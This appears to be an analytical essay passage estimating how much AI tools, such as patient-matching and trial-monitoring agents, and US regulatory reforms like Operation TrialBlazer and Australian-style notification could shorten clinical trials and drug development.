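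Vendors claim their AI tools halve the time it takes to select trial sites. Even if they are right, choosing a hospital takes less time than getting it ready, which involves negotiating a budget, passing local reviews and finding staff. Ranking hospitals better would help mainly by letting trials avoid those that go through all this and then recruit nobody.

### Finding patients

Matching patients to trials is the most studied use of AI in clinical trials. The tool compares a patient's medical record, including the doctors' notes, with each of the trial's eligibility criteria. It then gives staff a list of people who may qualify, often with the sentences from the record that support each judgement. Staff confirm that the patient qualifies, and a doctor explains the trial and asks for consent.

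The best-known system, TrialGPT, judged 87.3 percent of conditions correctly, compared with 88.7 to 90 percent for experts, according to Saram Consulting. It also reduced screening time by 42.6 percent in a test with only two doctors. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* cautions that nobody has yet shown such gains in routine hospital work.

In a randomised study of 355 patients with lung or bowel cancer, staff who used AI judged the patients' charts with 76.1 percent accuracy, compared with 71.5 percent for staff without it. The charts came from past patients, so the study could not show whether a trial would fill sooner. Saram Consulting notes that people often cite the study for the claim that AI lets staff screen 10 to 20 more patients a week, which is not in the paper.

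Faster screening can shorten recruitment only if staff lack the time to read every possible patient's record. If they already read them all, a faster tool saves them work but finds no new patients. If they can read only some, cutting the time per record by 42.6 percent lets them read 74 percent more. An average Phase III site, which enrols about seven patients in 16 months, could then enrol the same number in about nine months, provided that the extra patients were as likely to qualify and agree to take part.

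Both situations happen in practice. The company Paradigm Health tested its system on four cancer trials at a large group of community clinics. In three of them, the system gave staff 31 to 87 percent fewer patients to check without losing any who qualified, which saved work but wouldn't make a trial faster. In the fourth, it gave them 32 percent more patients to check and the number who qualified doubled, which would make a trial faster.

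Saram Consulting found no prospective study in which AI improved a trial's outcomes, but it seems to have missed a randomised comparison of RECTIFIER with manual screening, published in JAMA in 2025. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes RECTIFIER, which Unlu and colleagues built to screen patients for a heart failure trial. The system was 97.9 to 100 percent accurate on 13 eligibility criteria, compared with 91.7 to 100 percent for trained staff. In the JAMA study, staff using RECTIFIER enrolled patients at nearly twice the rate of staff who screened by hand. Only a few dozen patients enrolled, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but this is the best evidence so far that a matching tool can speed up recruitment.

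AI tools can also miss people. Saram Consulting cites a 2026 analysis of 121 studies in which AI found 91 percent of eligible patients on average. It found only 70 percent when it had to pick out a group of candidates from a larger population, so a hospital that relied on AI alone for that task would miss three in ten.

These tools are spreading anyway. Massive Bio, which sells one, says matching was four times faster in its own study of 3,804 cancer patients. In September the US National Cancer Institute announced TrialMatch, a tool to help cancer doctors find trials for their patients, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI launches AI tool to help match patients to clinical trials* (2026).

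### Checking the data

Trial sponsors employ monitors, known as clinical research associates, to check that each hospital follows the protocol and records its data correctly. The monitors visit the hospitals, compare the trial's data with medical records, and ask about anything missing or odd.

The software company Medable sells an AI agent that does part of this work. Pamela Tenaerts, Medable's chief medical officer, told PharmaVoice that the agent reviews data and drafts emails, which the monitor then checks. If a value is missing, the agent may ask the hospital for it without waiting for approval. The sponsor decides how much the agent may do alone.

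In August 2026 the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development published an estimate of what the agent is worth in cancer trials. Medable (2026) announced the results and described itself as a partner in the work, but didn't say who paid for it. Medable supplied the figures for the time its agent saves and what it costs, and Tufts combined them with its own data on typical cancer trials. The estimate therefore comes from a model rather than a comparison of trials with and without the agent.

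| Estimate | Phase II trial | Phase III trial |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost of visits to hospitals | $4.4 million | $5.6 million |
| Value of monitors' time saved on office work | $600,000 | $1.7 million |
| Net financial gain, excluding that office work | $7.5 million | $21 million |
| Gain for each dollar spent on the agent | $64 | $82 |

The net gain is an expected net present value. To calculate it, Tufts adds up the drug's future income and costs, reduces each amount according to how far off it is, and allows for the chance that the drug will fail. The gain is $11.3 million for Phase II and III together, less than for Phase III alone, presumably because a drug entering Phase II is more likely to fail. Medable also says that a company developing cancer drugs for 50 uses could gain $565 million, which is 50 times $11.3 million.

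Medable estimates the time saved at about 18 weeks. Enrolment would be 109 to 119 days faster, and the company could lock its database about two weeks sooner. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* and GEN, a biotechnology magazine, both gave the total as 10 weeks, but GEN also listed the two savings separately, and they add up to about 18 weeks.

Nearly nine-tenths of the saving therefore comes from faster enrolment, although the agent mainly checks data. Hospital staff who answer fewer questions from monitors might have more time to recruit, but Medable doesn't explain how it got the figure of almost four months. Much of the $21 million gain in Phase III also depends on this figure, because cheaper visits account for only $5.6 million and most of the rest must come from finishing the trial and selling the drug sooner.

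Eighteen weeks is about 8 percent of the length of an average Phase II or III cancer trial. The announcement is unclear on whether the 18 weeks covers both phases; if it does, the saving is about 4 percent. Tenaerts expects similar benefits in other diseases but acknowledged Medable has no data on them. Axios pointed out that time spent checking the agent's work could cancel out some of the savings, though Tenaerts says the model assumes a lot of human oversight.

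### Replacing part of the control group

The tools described so far help people run a trial. Synthetic control arms and digital twins would change the trial's design by reducing the number of participants who get a placebo or the standard treatment.

To build a synthetic control arm, researchers collect patient records from earlier trials or ordinary hospital care. They select patients who would have qualified for the new trial, give more weight to those who most resemble its participants, and compare their results with those of people taking the new drug. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* describes this approach as particularly relevant to rare heart conditions, where patients are hard to find.

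Replacing the control group with old patient records could cut recruitment from 16 months to four at the average Phase III trial's pace. In an ordinary trial with *n* patients in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/*n*), because chance affects both averages. If the old records are so numerous that chance hardly affects their average, the standard error falls to √(1/*n*). The treated group can then be half as large for the same precision, and the company recruits no control group, so it needs only a quarter of the patients.

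The old patients may differ from the new ones in some way the researchers haven't measured. In the earlier example of a blood pressure drug with a *d* of 0.2, a company would need 262 patients instead of 1,050. But if the old patients' readings were 3 points higher because their doctors treated them less well, a useless drug would seem to lower blood pressure by 3 points. The trial would wrongly find a benefit nine times out of ten, and recruiting more patients would make this mistake more likely. Old records are safest when a drug's effect is too large for such differences to explain, as with imatinib.

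A digital twin is a prediction of how one trial participant would do without the drug. Researchers make it by training a model on past patients, then giving it the participant's age, test results and medical history. They can still assign people to groups at random and use the predictions only to adjust for some of the differences between patients. A bad prediction then saves no time, but it doesn't make a useless drug look effective.

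If the predictions have a correlation of *r* with the actual results, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction *r*². A correlation of 0.5 would cut the number of patients by a quarter, which would shorten recruitment in an average Phase III trial by about four months. The real saving would usually be smaller, because statisticians already adjust for simple facts such as age and how ill a patient was at the start.

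Villa, Eadie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI-based augmentation of oncology clinical trials* that synthetic control arms and digital twins are still at an early stage. Few new trials have tested them, and problems of method and regulation remain unsolved. They find much better support for using AI, under human supervision, to identify patients, extract data and monitor trials. Even if regulators accepted synthetic control arms and digital twins, researchers would still have to follow the treated patients for as long as before.

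### What companies claim

The largest claims come from companies that sell AI tools or use them to make money from drugs. ConcertAI (2026) says its platform helps shorten trials by 10 to 20 months. In an average Phase III trial, start-up, recruitment and data cleaning take 25 months in total, so saving 20 would require cutting four-fifths of that time.

Formation Bio similarly claims to save up to half of a trial's time. The company buys three or four promising drugs a year, runs their trials and sells the ones that succeed. Its chief executive, Ben Liu, told Perrigo that it had sold one drug to Sanofi in a deal worth €545 million. It also had a minority stake in another that was sold to Eli Lilly for just under $2 billion. These sales show that Formation Bio can pick drugs that other companies want, but not how much faster its trials were.

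Anthropic has better access to ordinary trials through its deal with ICON, which runs trials for drugmakers. If ICON published how long its trials took before and after its staff began using Claude, those figures would be far more useful than figures on how long Claude takes to write a report.

Some popular figures seem to have no original source. Saram Consulting traced the claim that machine learning speeds up trials by 30 to 50 percent to a 2026 review that cited nothing to support it. Saram sells AI products to drug companies, so it has little obvious reason to play down what AI can do. Bain & Company, which also advises the industry, reported from a survey that on average only 28 percent of AI pilots went into regular use. It described the improvements as incremental and isolated.

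### The FDA's pilot and real-time trials

The FDA could help produce better evidence. In April 2026 it asked for advice on a pilot in which companies would use AI in early trials for tasks such as recruiting patients, choosing doses, watching for side effects and deciding whether to go on to the next phase (*AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information*, docket FDA-2026-N-4390). The agency asked how to measure the time a trial takes to start, enrol patients and finish, and whether to compare the results with past trials, simulations or trials running at the same time without AI. Comparing the results with similar trials run without AI would address what the Tufts model leaves open.

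Almost 240 organisations and individuals replied to the FDA about its proposed AI pilot, according to *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026). BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, could not tell whether the FDA mainly wanted to promote AI or to receive trial data sooner. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy thought three to six months was rather short for the pilot. An average Phase II trial takes almost seven months to get from its final protocol to its first patient, so a pilot of that length could not follow one from beginning to end.

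BIO's confusion is understandable because the FDA announced the request together with a project on real-time trials. Normally, hospital staff copy data from medical records into a separate system, the sponsor collects and analyses it, and the FDA sees it much later. In a real-time trial, the sponsor and the FDA agree in advance on signals, such as particular side effects or signs of benefit, and software sends these to the agency during the trial.

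AstraZeneca's Phase II trial in mantle cell lymphoma and Amgen's Phase Ib trial in small-cell lung cancer are testing this with Paradigm Health's software. By April the FDA had received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial. This showed that the connection worked, but not that it saved time. In June, Schell's *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* quoted Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania, which is taking part, as saying it was "still too early to say" whether the system was more efficient. By then the project's two most prominent supporters, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had left the agency.

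The FDA hopes to remove most of the gap between trial phases. These gaps make up about 15 percent of a drug's development time, so shortening them could save more time than any of the tools above. But sending data to the FDA sooner would not help companies that decide late or don't have staff ready.

Janet Woodcock, who used to run the FDA, doubts that real-time review will achieve much. She told Potter (2026), in *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape*, that it is "an extremely modest tool" for special circumstances. The agency has only hundreds of reviewers for many thousands of trials, and independent committees already watch for harm. These committees can see who is getting the drug, whereas FDA staff looking at a blinded trial would struggle to interpret a single side effect. Woodcock thinks trials that join one phase to the next, as the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial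 did, would save more time.

The FDA planned to choose the pilot's participants in August. In November, Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that it "remains to be demonstrated" whether real-time reporting will shorten development much.

### How much of a trial these savings reach

The average Phase III trial takes about 47 months, including report writing. The table combines the Tufts estimates, which cover only cancer, with Amodei's account of report writing. Both rely on figures from companies that sell the tools.

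| Step | Time now | Claimed saving from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 7 months | No good estimate |
| Recruitment | 16 months | Nearly 4 months |
| Follow-up after recruitment | 20 months | None |
| Data cleaning | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| Writing the report | 2 months | About 8 weeks |
| Total | 47 months | About 6 months |

On these figures, today's tools could shorten a Phase III trial by about 13 percent. If every hospital recruited twice as fast, roughly as in the RECTIFIER study, the total saving would be about ten months, or 22 percent. That would help patients and companies a great deal without requiring any change in the rules. Teslo's phrase "at the margins" fits the 13 percent saving better than the 22 percent one, but even the larger saving would leave a trial of about three years.

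Event-driven trials would gain less from faster recruitment, because patients who join early already add to the total patient time while the company recruits others. If the company finishes recruiting the same number of people eight months sooner, less patient time has built up by then, and it has to follow everyone for longer afterwards. The trial ends only about four months sooner, so even with recruitment at twice the speed, all the tools together would save about six and a half months out of 47.

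## How much time would changing the rules save?

Teslo expects new rules to save more time than software will. Her main proposal is to let most first trials of ordinary drugs start without the FDA's permission, as Australia does. Drugs would then reach their first volunteers sooner, but the large trials at the end of development would take just as long.

### Four routes to a first trial

In the United States, a company often begins by asking the FDA for a meeting about its plans, which can take up to 60 days to arrange. It then finishes the animal tests and manufacturing work and files an application to test the drug in people, called an IND. Companies file an average of 380 days after asking for the meeting, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the FDA's parent department, HHS. The FDA has 30 days to review the application. The company also needs an ethics committee's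 approval and a contract with the hospital, which can add as much as 13 months.

In Australia, the company sends its protocol and safety data to an ethics committee, whose doctors and toxicologists judge whether the trial is safe enough. Once the committee approves the trial, the company notifies the national regulator under the Clinical Trial Notification (CTN) scheme and can begin. The regulator doesn't repeat the scientific review, but it can inspect the trial or stop it. Trials of some of the riskiest treatments need the regulator's permission under a separate scheme.

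China's regulator reviews applications in about the same time as the FDA. HHS reports that companies in China must commit to starting the trial within 12 weeks of applying. For cell and gene therapies, doctors can also start their own trials under more flexible rules, with some loss of oversight and quality.

In Britain, the company sends one application, which the regulator and an ethics committee review at the same time. Britain also has a notification scheme that relaxes the review for certain lower-risk late trials, when doctors already know the drug well, but it excludes first trials in people. Australia relaxes the review for these first trials, when doctors know least about the drug, though these trials are also the smallest.

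| Country | Who reviews a first trial | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA and ethics committee | 30 days for the FDA, then up to 13 months |
| Australia | Ethics committee, with notice to the regulator | Under 70 days from final protocol to start |
| China | Regulator and ethics committee | Start within 12 weeks of applying |
| Britain | Regulator and ethics committee together | 62 percent of commercial drug trials, of all phases, recruit someone within 150 days |

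### Is Australia twice as fast?

Teslo says Australian sites can begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones, but her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry. The 70-day figure is only slightly better supported. HHS took it from a white paper by Novotech, a company that runs trials in Australia and benefits when drugmakers go there, and the file's name suggests that it dates from 2016. According to the same passage, hospitals need 6 to 12 weeks to get ready, and 12 weeks is 84 days, which is already longer than 70.

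In Getz's figures, an average Phase II trial takes 204 days from final protocol to first patient. If first trials in the United States took that long, Australia would be almost three times as fast. But a first trial usually needs only one or a few sites, so it should be quicker to set up than a Phase II trial. Teslo's factor of two is plausible, though the evidence for it is weak.

The official comparison with China is also flawed, because it sets the slow end of the American range against a single Chinese figure. Karim Mikhail, who runs the FDA's centre for biological drugs, wrote in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that Phase I trials can take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China.

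Companies spend some of the 380 days before an American application making the drug and testing it in animals, which they would have to do wherever they ran the trial. Small companies also choose Australia because its government refunds up to 43.5 percent of their eligible research costs, so the country's popularity for early trials doesn't prove that its approval system is much faster.

### What notification would change

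Under Teslo's proposal, accredited ethics committees with more scientific expertise would take over reviewing most first trials of small-molecule drugs (ordinary chemical drugs, not antibodies or gene therapies). The company would notify the FDA instead of asking for permission. The FDA could still inspect a trial or put it on hold, and it would step in for high-risk treatments such as new gene therapies. Teslo thinks that having both the FDA and an ethics committee review these trials is redundant.

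Dropping the FDA's review would save 30 days at most. Reducing the preparation for it could save more. Companies are afraid of a clinical hold and unsure what the FDA wants, so they send it too much. HHS says, for example, that some companies submit more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps, when the FDA only needs enough to cover the trial. Others work out how they would manufacture the drug for sale, although most drugs at this stage will fail. HHS believes that asking only for what a first trial requires could save 6 to 12 months.

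Notification might reduce this extra work, because companies would no longer have to guess what the FDA wants. But they would have to guess what the ethics committee wants instead, and a committee solely responsible for the volunteers' safety might ask for just as much. The FDA can also get much of the benefit while keeping its review, by telling companies clearly what to leave out. In June 2026 it began publishing such advice and opened a telephone line for questions about first trials.

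### Would volunteers be less safe?

The best figures on what the FDA's review catches come from *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), by the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical products and opposes faster approval. It cites a study of 1,410 first applications from the 2013 financial year. The FDA put 125 of them (8.9 percent) on hold, and more than half of those trials went ahead within a year. The centre concludes that the FDA hasn't shown its review to be a major cause of delay, and that holds are a critical safeguard.

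About one application in eleven had a problem that the FDA considered serious enough to stop the trial. We don't know how many of those trials would have hurt someone, because the volunteers never took the drug in its original form. Most of the holds involved manufacturing problems. Doctors and toxicologists may not notice an impurity or a batch that breaks down in storage, so Teslo's committees would also need experts in drug manufacturing.

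Ethics committees also differ in quality and independence. American committees may belong to a university, a hospital or a private company, and some operate for profit. If a company can choose which committee reviews its trial, it has a reason to pick a lenient one, which gives committees that want repeat business a reason to be lenient. These incentives matter more when no one else reviews the science. Teslo proposes accreditation and transparent governance, which could work, but somebody would have to inspect the committees and publish their records.

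The disaster people most often raise in this debate happened in London in March 2006. Six healthy men took TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, at a five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart. Within hours, all six were dangerously ill as their immune systems attacked their organs. They survived, but one lost fingers and toes. The monkeys had been unharmed because, as scientists later found, their corresponding immune cells lack the protein that the antibody acts on.

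TGN1412 is a poor argument against notification, because the British regulator had reviewed and approved the trial. Teslo's proposal also wouldn't cover a new kind of antibody. A January 2016 trial in Rennes, France, is a better test of her proposal, because the drug, BIA 10-2474, was a small molecule, the kind she considers suitable for notification. The French regulator had approved that trial too, but one volunteer died and five others went to hospital. The morning after the first man fell ill, the staff gave the others another dose.

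Both disasters show the importance of how staff run a trial, for example whether they treat one person first and wait before treating the others. An ethics committee can insist on that as easily as a regulator can, so neither disaster shows that a second review prevents deaths. But the Rennes trial shows that a small molecule isn't necessarily low-risk.

Teslo, HHS and the National Center for Health Research all argue without comparing injuries under the two systems, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter. The comparison would also be hard to make, because disasters are so rare. If Australia had run 3,000 first trials without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 trials, by the rule of three. If the American risk were 1 in 5,000, Australia's could be five times as high without anyone being able to tell. Minor injuries and near misses are more common,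 so they would be a better basis for comparison if both countries recorded them the same way.

### Operation TrialBlazer

On 22 June 2026, four months after Teslo's essay, HHS (2026) announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms meant to bring early trials back to the United States. China's share of the world's Phase I trials had passed the US share in 2021. Pagliarulo and DiAngelo point out in *Making sense of Operation TrialBlazer* that many of the plan's FDA policies were already under way.

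The new part closest to Teslo's proposal is the Expedited IND Pilot. A company works with an outside institution, such as a university hospital or a contract research organisation, that advises it on its animal tests, manufacturing and protocol. The company can also show the FDA each part of its application as it becomes ready, instead of relying on a single meeting. *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) explains that the 30-day review stays and begins only when the whole application is in. The FDA hopes to save more time by having the ethics committee start on a draft protocol, so that the committee's approval and the hospital contracts are almost ready when the FDA finishes its review.

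Teslo wants outside experts to replace the FDA's review, but the pilot adds their review to the FDA's. MRCT Center's *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) supports the goal but warns that the pilot could add complexity, cost and conflicts of interest. *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug industry groups asked for clearer guidance on the outside institutions' role. The National Center for Health Research opposes the pilot as proposed. It objects that companies would pay the institutions that judge their work, and wants the FDA to see each institution's unedited assessment.

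The FDA formally launched the pilot on 15 September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). In November the agency's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, described significant interest in it, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. The first applications should arrive in 2027, according to the schedule in BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026), so nobody can yet say how much time the pilot saves.

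Other parts of the plan would also affect later trials. When a trial has no federal funding, each hospital's ethics committee may review the same protocol separately. The FDA is considering a rule that would require one review for all the hospitals, which is already required for most federally funded research. An average Phase III trial has 106 sites, so this change could save more time than notification. It wouldn't help with budget negotiations or staff shortages.

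HHS is also asking whether anti-kickback rules make it too hard to pay people for taking part in trials, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). Some patients risk losing public health insurance if they accept payment. Changing these rules could speed up recruitment, which takes much longer than the FDA's review of an IND.

### Delays that companies cause themselves

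The law firm Cooley agrees with Teslo about AI. It argues that the regulatory process is the problem, and that using AI within the FDA's existing system can't fix it. But new rules won't remove the part of the delay that companies cause.

In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca of QuantHealth called the plan a step in the right direction but said that faster regulation doesn't necessarily bring scientific success. He thinks companies often design their trials badly. QuantHealth sells AI for designing trials, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but an HHS study supports it, finding that 45 percent of protocol changes were at least somewhat avoidable. If the same share applies to the 3.5 substantial changes in an average Phase III protocol, companies could avoid about one and a half of them, and some changes add months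 to a trial.

### One large trial or two

For decades the FDA normally wanted two successful large trials before approving a drug. In February 2026 it moved to one, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a draft guidance in June set out when a single rigorous trial is enough, together with other evidence confirming its result.

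Requiring one trial instead of two saves more money than time. Companies usually run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one saves time only if they were competing for the same patients. Generate Biomedicines, for example, is recruiting 786 people for each of its two asthma trials, which should take about two years. If every site recruited for a single trial instead, recruitment could take about one year. Cancer drugs would benefit less, since the FDA has long approved many of them on one trial.

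The second trial protects patients from useless drugs that pass the first by luck. At the usual 5 percent threshold, half of the false results would favour the drug, so a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The second trial also rejects some drugs that work. If each trial has 90 percent power, a drug that works has a 90 percent chance of passing one and an 81 percent chance of passing both.

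Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase III and half of them work.

| Trials required | Good drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Two | 40.5 | 9.5 | 0.03 |

With one trial instead of two, patients get four or five more good drugs and about one more useless one. Most people would probably accept that, and the confirming evidence should improve the odds further. The loss of safety data is harder to make up. If half of the people in each asthma trial take the drug and none has a particular side effect, the risk of that side effect could still be as high as about 1 in 262 after both trials, or 1 in 131 after one.

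### Trials without phases

On 30 September 2026, HHS announced a more ambitious programme called SURPASS, run by ARPA-H. Teams that include a drug company will compete for five years of funding to test drugs in new kinds of trial. According to Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, ARPA-H is looking for trials without separate phases, analysis of the data while a trial is running, and automation. ARPA-H announced three related projects the same day, one of which will use AI to help prepare hospitals that have never run a trial. HHS is also considering ending the phased system altogether, according to Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*.

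The programme's manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Owens that savings were hard to predict, but there was "no reason why we cannot cut timeline in half or more". Joining the phases would not halve the time by itself. It would remove the gaps between trials, which take about 17 months of a typical drug's 9.3 years, and setting up two fewer trials might save another 14 months. These savings total at most 28 percent, and less if companies already do some of the setup during the gaps. To halve the time, the teams would also have to recruit fewer patients or follow them for less time.

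Testing several drugs against the same control group reduces the number of patients needed. Four separate trials need four treatment groups and four control groups, but a joint trial of the four drugs needs only one control group. If all the groups are the same size, the joint trial needs five-eighths as many patients. If the four trials would otherwise recruit from the same pool of patients, recruitment could fall from 16 months to 10. Rival companies would have to agree to share a trial, which is one reason to involve the government.

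*ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026), by the physicians' organisation Doctors for America, objects to another part of the plan, replacing some human data with computer models. The group warns that smaller trials may miss rare or delayed harms, which would then emerge only once many people are taking a drug. It also says ARPA-H hasn't told the public how it will validate the models or audit AI that handles safety reports. The objection is reasonable, since without standards set in advance, officials could accept a model because they like its results. It applies much less to closing the gaps between phases or sharing a control group, since both still rely on evidence from real patients.

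### How much of the whole path

A drug takes about 11 years to get from the first FDA meeting to approval, if we add the 380 days before the IND and seven months of start-up to IQVIA's 9.3 years. The table gives rough estimates of the time each reform would save.

| Reform | Possible saving |
|---|---|
| Asking for less data before a first trial | 6 to 12 months, by HHS's estimate |
| Starting the first trial as fast as Australia, including notification | About 5 months |
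| Closing the gaps between trials | Up to 17 months |
| Requiring one large trial instead of two | Usually little, sometimes a year |

The first two reforms would save 11 to 17 months, or 8 to 13 percent of the path. That is more than the six months or so that today's AI tools might save in a Phase III trial, but it is not a revolutionary change. Closing the gaps could save the same amount again, though companies cause many of these gaps by making decisions late. None of these reforms would shorten the roughly 20 months of follow-up after an average Phase III trial finishes recruiting. Accepting surrogate endpoints could shorten follow-up, but it requires different evidence.

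A faster start matters more for Teslo's learning trials. Suppose a small trial takes a year and redesigning the drug afterward takes six months. If starting the trial takes 14 months, the worst case in HHS's figures, each round takes 32 months and fewer than four fit in a decade. If starting takes seven months, which is more typical in America, almost five fit. At Australian speed, a round takes about 20 months and almost six fit. This is the best argument for her proposal, and it doesn't depend on how long Phase III takes. But companies in a hurry can already run trials in Australia, so American reform would help American hospitals and patients more than it would help drug development worldwide.

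### Is one year worth $10 trillion?

Macias (2026), in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, reported an estimate that approving drugs one year sooner would be worth more than $10 trillion to consumers and producers. If every future drug arrived a year earlier, patients would always have about one extra year's worth of new drugs. The FDA approved 46 in 2025, so to reach $10 trillion, each would have to be worth about $217 billion over its lifetime.

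At $150,000 per year of healthy life, a value commonly used in the US, that is about 1.4 million healthy years per drug. Imatinib might reach that total. If 9,000 Americans a year develop the leukaemia it treats, and the drug gives each of them 15 more years, it would take about 11 years of new patients. Most new drugs do far less good than imatinib. Counting company profits and patients in other countries would make the figure easier to reach, but it still looks high.

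Even a much smaller figure would justify a lot of effort. If a year were worth $1 trillion, each month saved would be worth about $83 billion. But the value of an earlier approval depends on how the time is saved. Patients lose nothing if hospitals sign their contracts sooner. If regulators instead require less follow-up, some patients will suffer harms that a longer trial would have revealed, and those harms have to be subtracted from the total.
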